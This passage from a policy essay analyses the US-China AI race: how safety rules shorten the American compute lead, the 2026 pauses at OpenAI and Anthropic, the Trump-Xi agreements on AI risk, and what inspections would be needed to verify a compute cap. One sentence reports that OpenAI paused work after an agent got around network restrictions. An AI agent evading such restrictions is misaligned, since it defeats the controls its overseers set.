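This can also be put in terms of time. Alexander says a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2 percent cost shortens the lead by

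(log 1.02 / log 10) × 12 to 24 months ≈ 0.1 to 0.2 months

or about three to six days. Even a 10 percent cost would take off only two to four weeks. Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Large legal sales of advanced chips could reduce the ratio to about two.

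His lead of one to two years is longer than the four to eight months in the best measurements, and compute is only a rough guide to a model's quality. But his conclusion doesn't depend much on the length of the lead, because 2 percent of a short lead is also small. He is right that rules requiring companies to test their models and publish safety plans take up little of the lead, but he doesn't count the delay from a rule that makes a company wait. He leaves out unilateral pauses because most people who want a pause want every country to join it. He also thinks laws that burden the hospitals, schools and small companies that use AI could do more harm than rules for developers, since China hopes to win by using AI widely.

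Safety rules might even lengthen the American lead. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect their model weights, which may make theft harder. Tracking where chips go would make them harder to smuggle. A modest rule that prevents an accident could also spare the industry much harsher rules later.

### The pauses of 2026

American companies slowed down in 2026, which is some evidence that a leader will give up part of its lead to be careful. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused more work with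 its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

If all American progress stopped for two weeks and Chinese progress didn't, the United States would lose between 6 and 12 percent of a lead of four to eight months. Only part of OpenAI's work stopped, so the loss was probably smaller. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in early September. The August pauses show that a leading company can spare a few weeks for caution, which is more time than Alexander's rules would take. They don't show that a company would pause for six months, or before its models had broken into anyone's systems.

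Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down alone. One would expect both choices from the RAND model, because an outside evaluator slows a company only a little, while a company gains much more from slowing down if its rivals do too.

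Amodei's essay is also evidence that people can want both an American lead and restraint, as Anthropic does. But if Chinese laboratories kept going, an American slowdown would use up the lead that was supposed to make slowing down safe. Beijing dismissed the American calls for restraint, and Trump said in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes".

### What Trump and Xi agreed

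Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to Ng, the Beijing and Washington meetings together led to agreements on trade, investment and better communication about AI risks. The Beijing meeting produced a joint Board of Trade. The most definite commitments on AI came in Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to hold a separate dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

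The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but official Chinese accounts of the November meeting still refer to artificial intelligence. The wording could matter in a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense would cover far fewer systems than a limit on AI in general.

Trump told reporters in Washington that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that he didn't want to open up its technology to China. If he believes this, he should see more room for caution than the measured lead suggests. Instead, he concluded that the country that is ahead has no reason to share anything.

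The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as urging the two countries to work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

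According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's official summary also says both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. The White House had not published its own summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting, so readers could not check Bessent's version against an official American text. Even his version would not restrict the race to build better models, because it covers how armies use AI and sets no limit on what laboratories may develop.

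The dispute over chips continued, with China's foreign and commerce ministries objecting to the new American limits on remote access to chips. According to CNA, Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and China's summary did not include them. Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

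These modest talks could still lower the risk. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that contact between the two governments can make AI systems safer in both countries and show each side what precautions the other takes. A government that learns its rival tests models carefully has less reason to cut corners. The information that increased the danger in the 2013 model was about how capable each team was, and learning that a rival is close behind may give a government more reason to cut corners.

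### What verifying a limit would require

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks building powerful AI first would not be enough for the United States, even if it did so safely. China could build a similar system later. If that system could disrupt American nuclear command even a small fraction of the time, a better American system would not remove the danger. Adler therefore thinks a good outcome may require containment, meaning that China never reaches certain abilities, and a way to verify that it has stopped trying. China has the same interest in containing the United States, so each country could offer limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on the other's.

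The United States might need a dominant lead to force China to accept such a limit, and Adler does not assume it will get one. An agreement would not require either side to win first, but it would need the same inspections. Methods for proving that a country is not building a particular kind of AI are still poorly developed.

The governments would first have to choose something they can measure. The most dangerous abilities are hard to define and may appear only after training. Computing power is easier to measure, so a treaty might cap the size of training runs. Inspectors would then need to know where the advanced chips are, what people use them for, and whether anyone has hidden chips. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centers and devices that confirm a chip's location. Hidden chips would be the hardest part, since China makes some of its own and companies have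 smuggled others.

The smaller a hidden project is, the better inspections have to be to find it. By the rough estimate given earlier, 750 Nvidia H100 chips would need about seven years to train a model like GPT-5, so about 5,000 could do it in one year. A data center that large would be fairly hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity. But algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If that continued for three more years, fewer than 200 chips could train the same model in a year, and they would fit in an ordinary server room. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A cap on computing power would therefore give the governments more time, but they would have to keep lowering it.

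Inspectors would also have to check whether a laboratory was obeying the limit without learning how its models work. Otherwise inspections would help a follower copy the leader, and both countries would have good reason to refuse them. The United States would have to admit inspectors to data centers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to open up American technology.

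Finally, each side would need time to respond if the other cheated. If a secret project could reach a dangerous ability in six months, annual inspections would come too late. Adler also recommends reducing the harm a single violation could do, for example by better defending critical systems. Governments would have to start tracking chips well before they agreed on any limit, because inspectors could not easily trace millions of unrecorded chips later.
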